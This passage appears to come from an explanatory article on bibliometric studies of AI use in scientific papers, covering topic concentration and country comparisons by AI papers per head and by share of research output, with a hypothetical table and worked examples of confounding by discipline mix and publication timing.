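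The studies also treat time differently. The ubiquity figures show a trend, while the topic figures mostly pool many years and compare AI papers with others. AI could be reaching new topics every year and still be more concentrated than the rest of the literature. Hao and colleagues report that AI papers from 2023 onwards still covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, but this doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

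### Which countries use AI most?

The answer depends on whether a country's AI papers are divided by its population or by its total output. These two hypothetical countries publish the same number of papers.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 200 million |
| Papers a year | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| AI papers a year | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| AI papers per 100,000 people | 12 | 2 |
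| AI papers as a share of output | 3% | 10% |

Castro-Torres and colleagues compared countries by AI papers per head and by AI's share of national research output. They used 77.5 million works published between 2002 and 2024, assigning each to the country of its first author's institution. North America, northern and western Europe and Australia have the most AI papers per head, along with some countries whose research systems have grown more recently, such as China, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Sub-Saharan Africa has very few. The countries where AI makes up the largest share of research output are in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria. India and its neighbours stand out by share but not per head.

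Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that some countries in the global South are focusing their resources on AI, while the larger research systems of the North use a wider variety of methods. Differences in the mix of disciplines could produce the same pattern. Suppose that in every country 20% of computer science papers use AI, and 4% of all other papers do. AI would then appear in 5.6% of papers from a country where computer science makes up 10% of output, and in 10.4% where it makes up 40%, even though the rate of AI use within each field is the same in both countries.

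The figures also pool 23 years, so they depend on when each country published. A country that published most of its papers after 2015, when AI was already common, will have a higher share than one with steady output since 2002, even if their shares were identical in every year. Comparing countries within one discipline and one recent year would remove the effects of both discipline and timing, and would show whether a chemist in India is more likely to use AI than a chemist in Germany.
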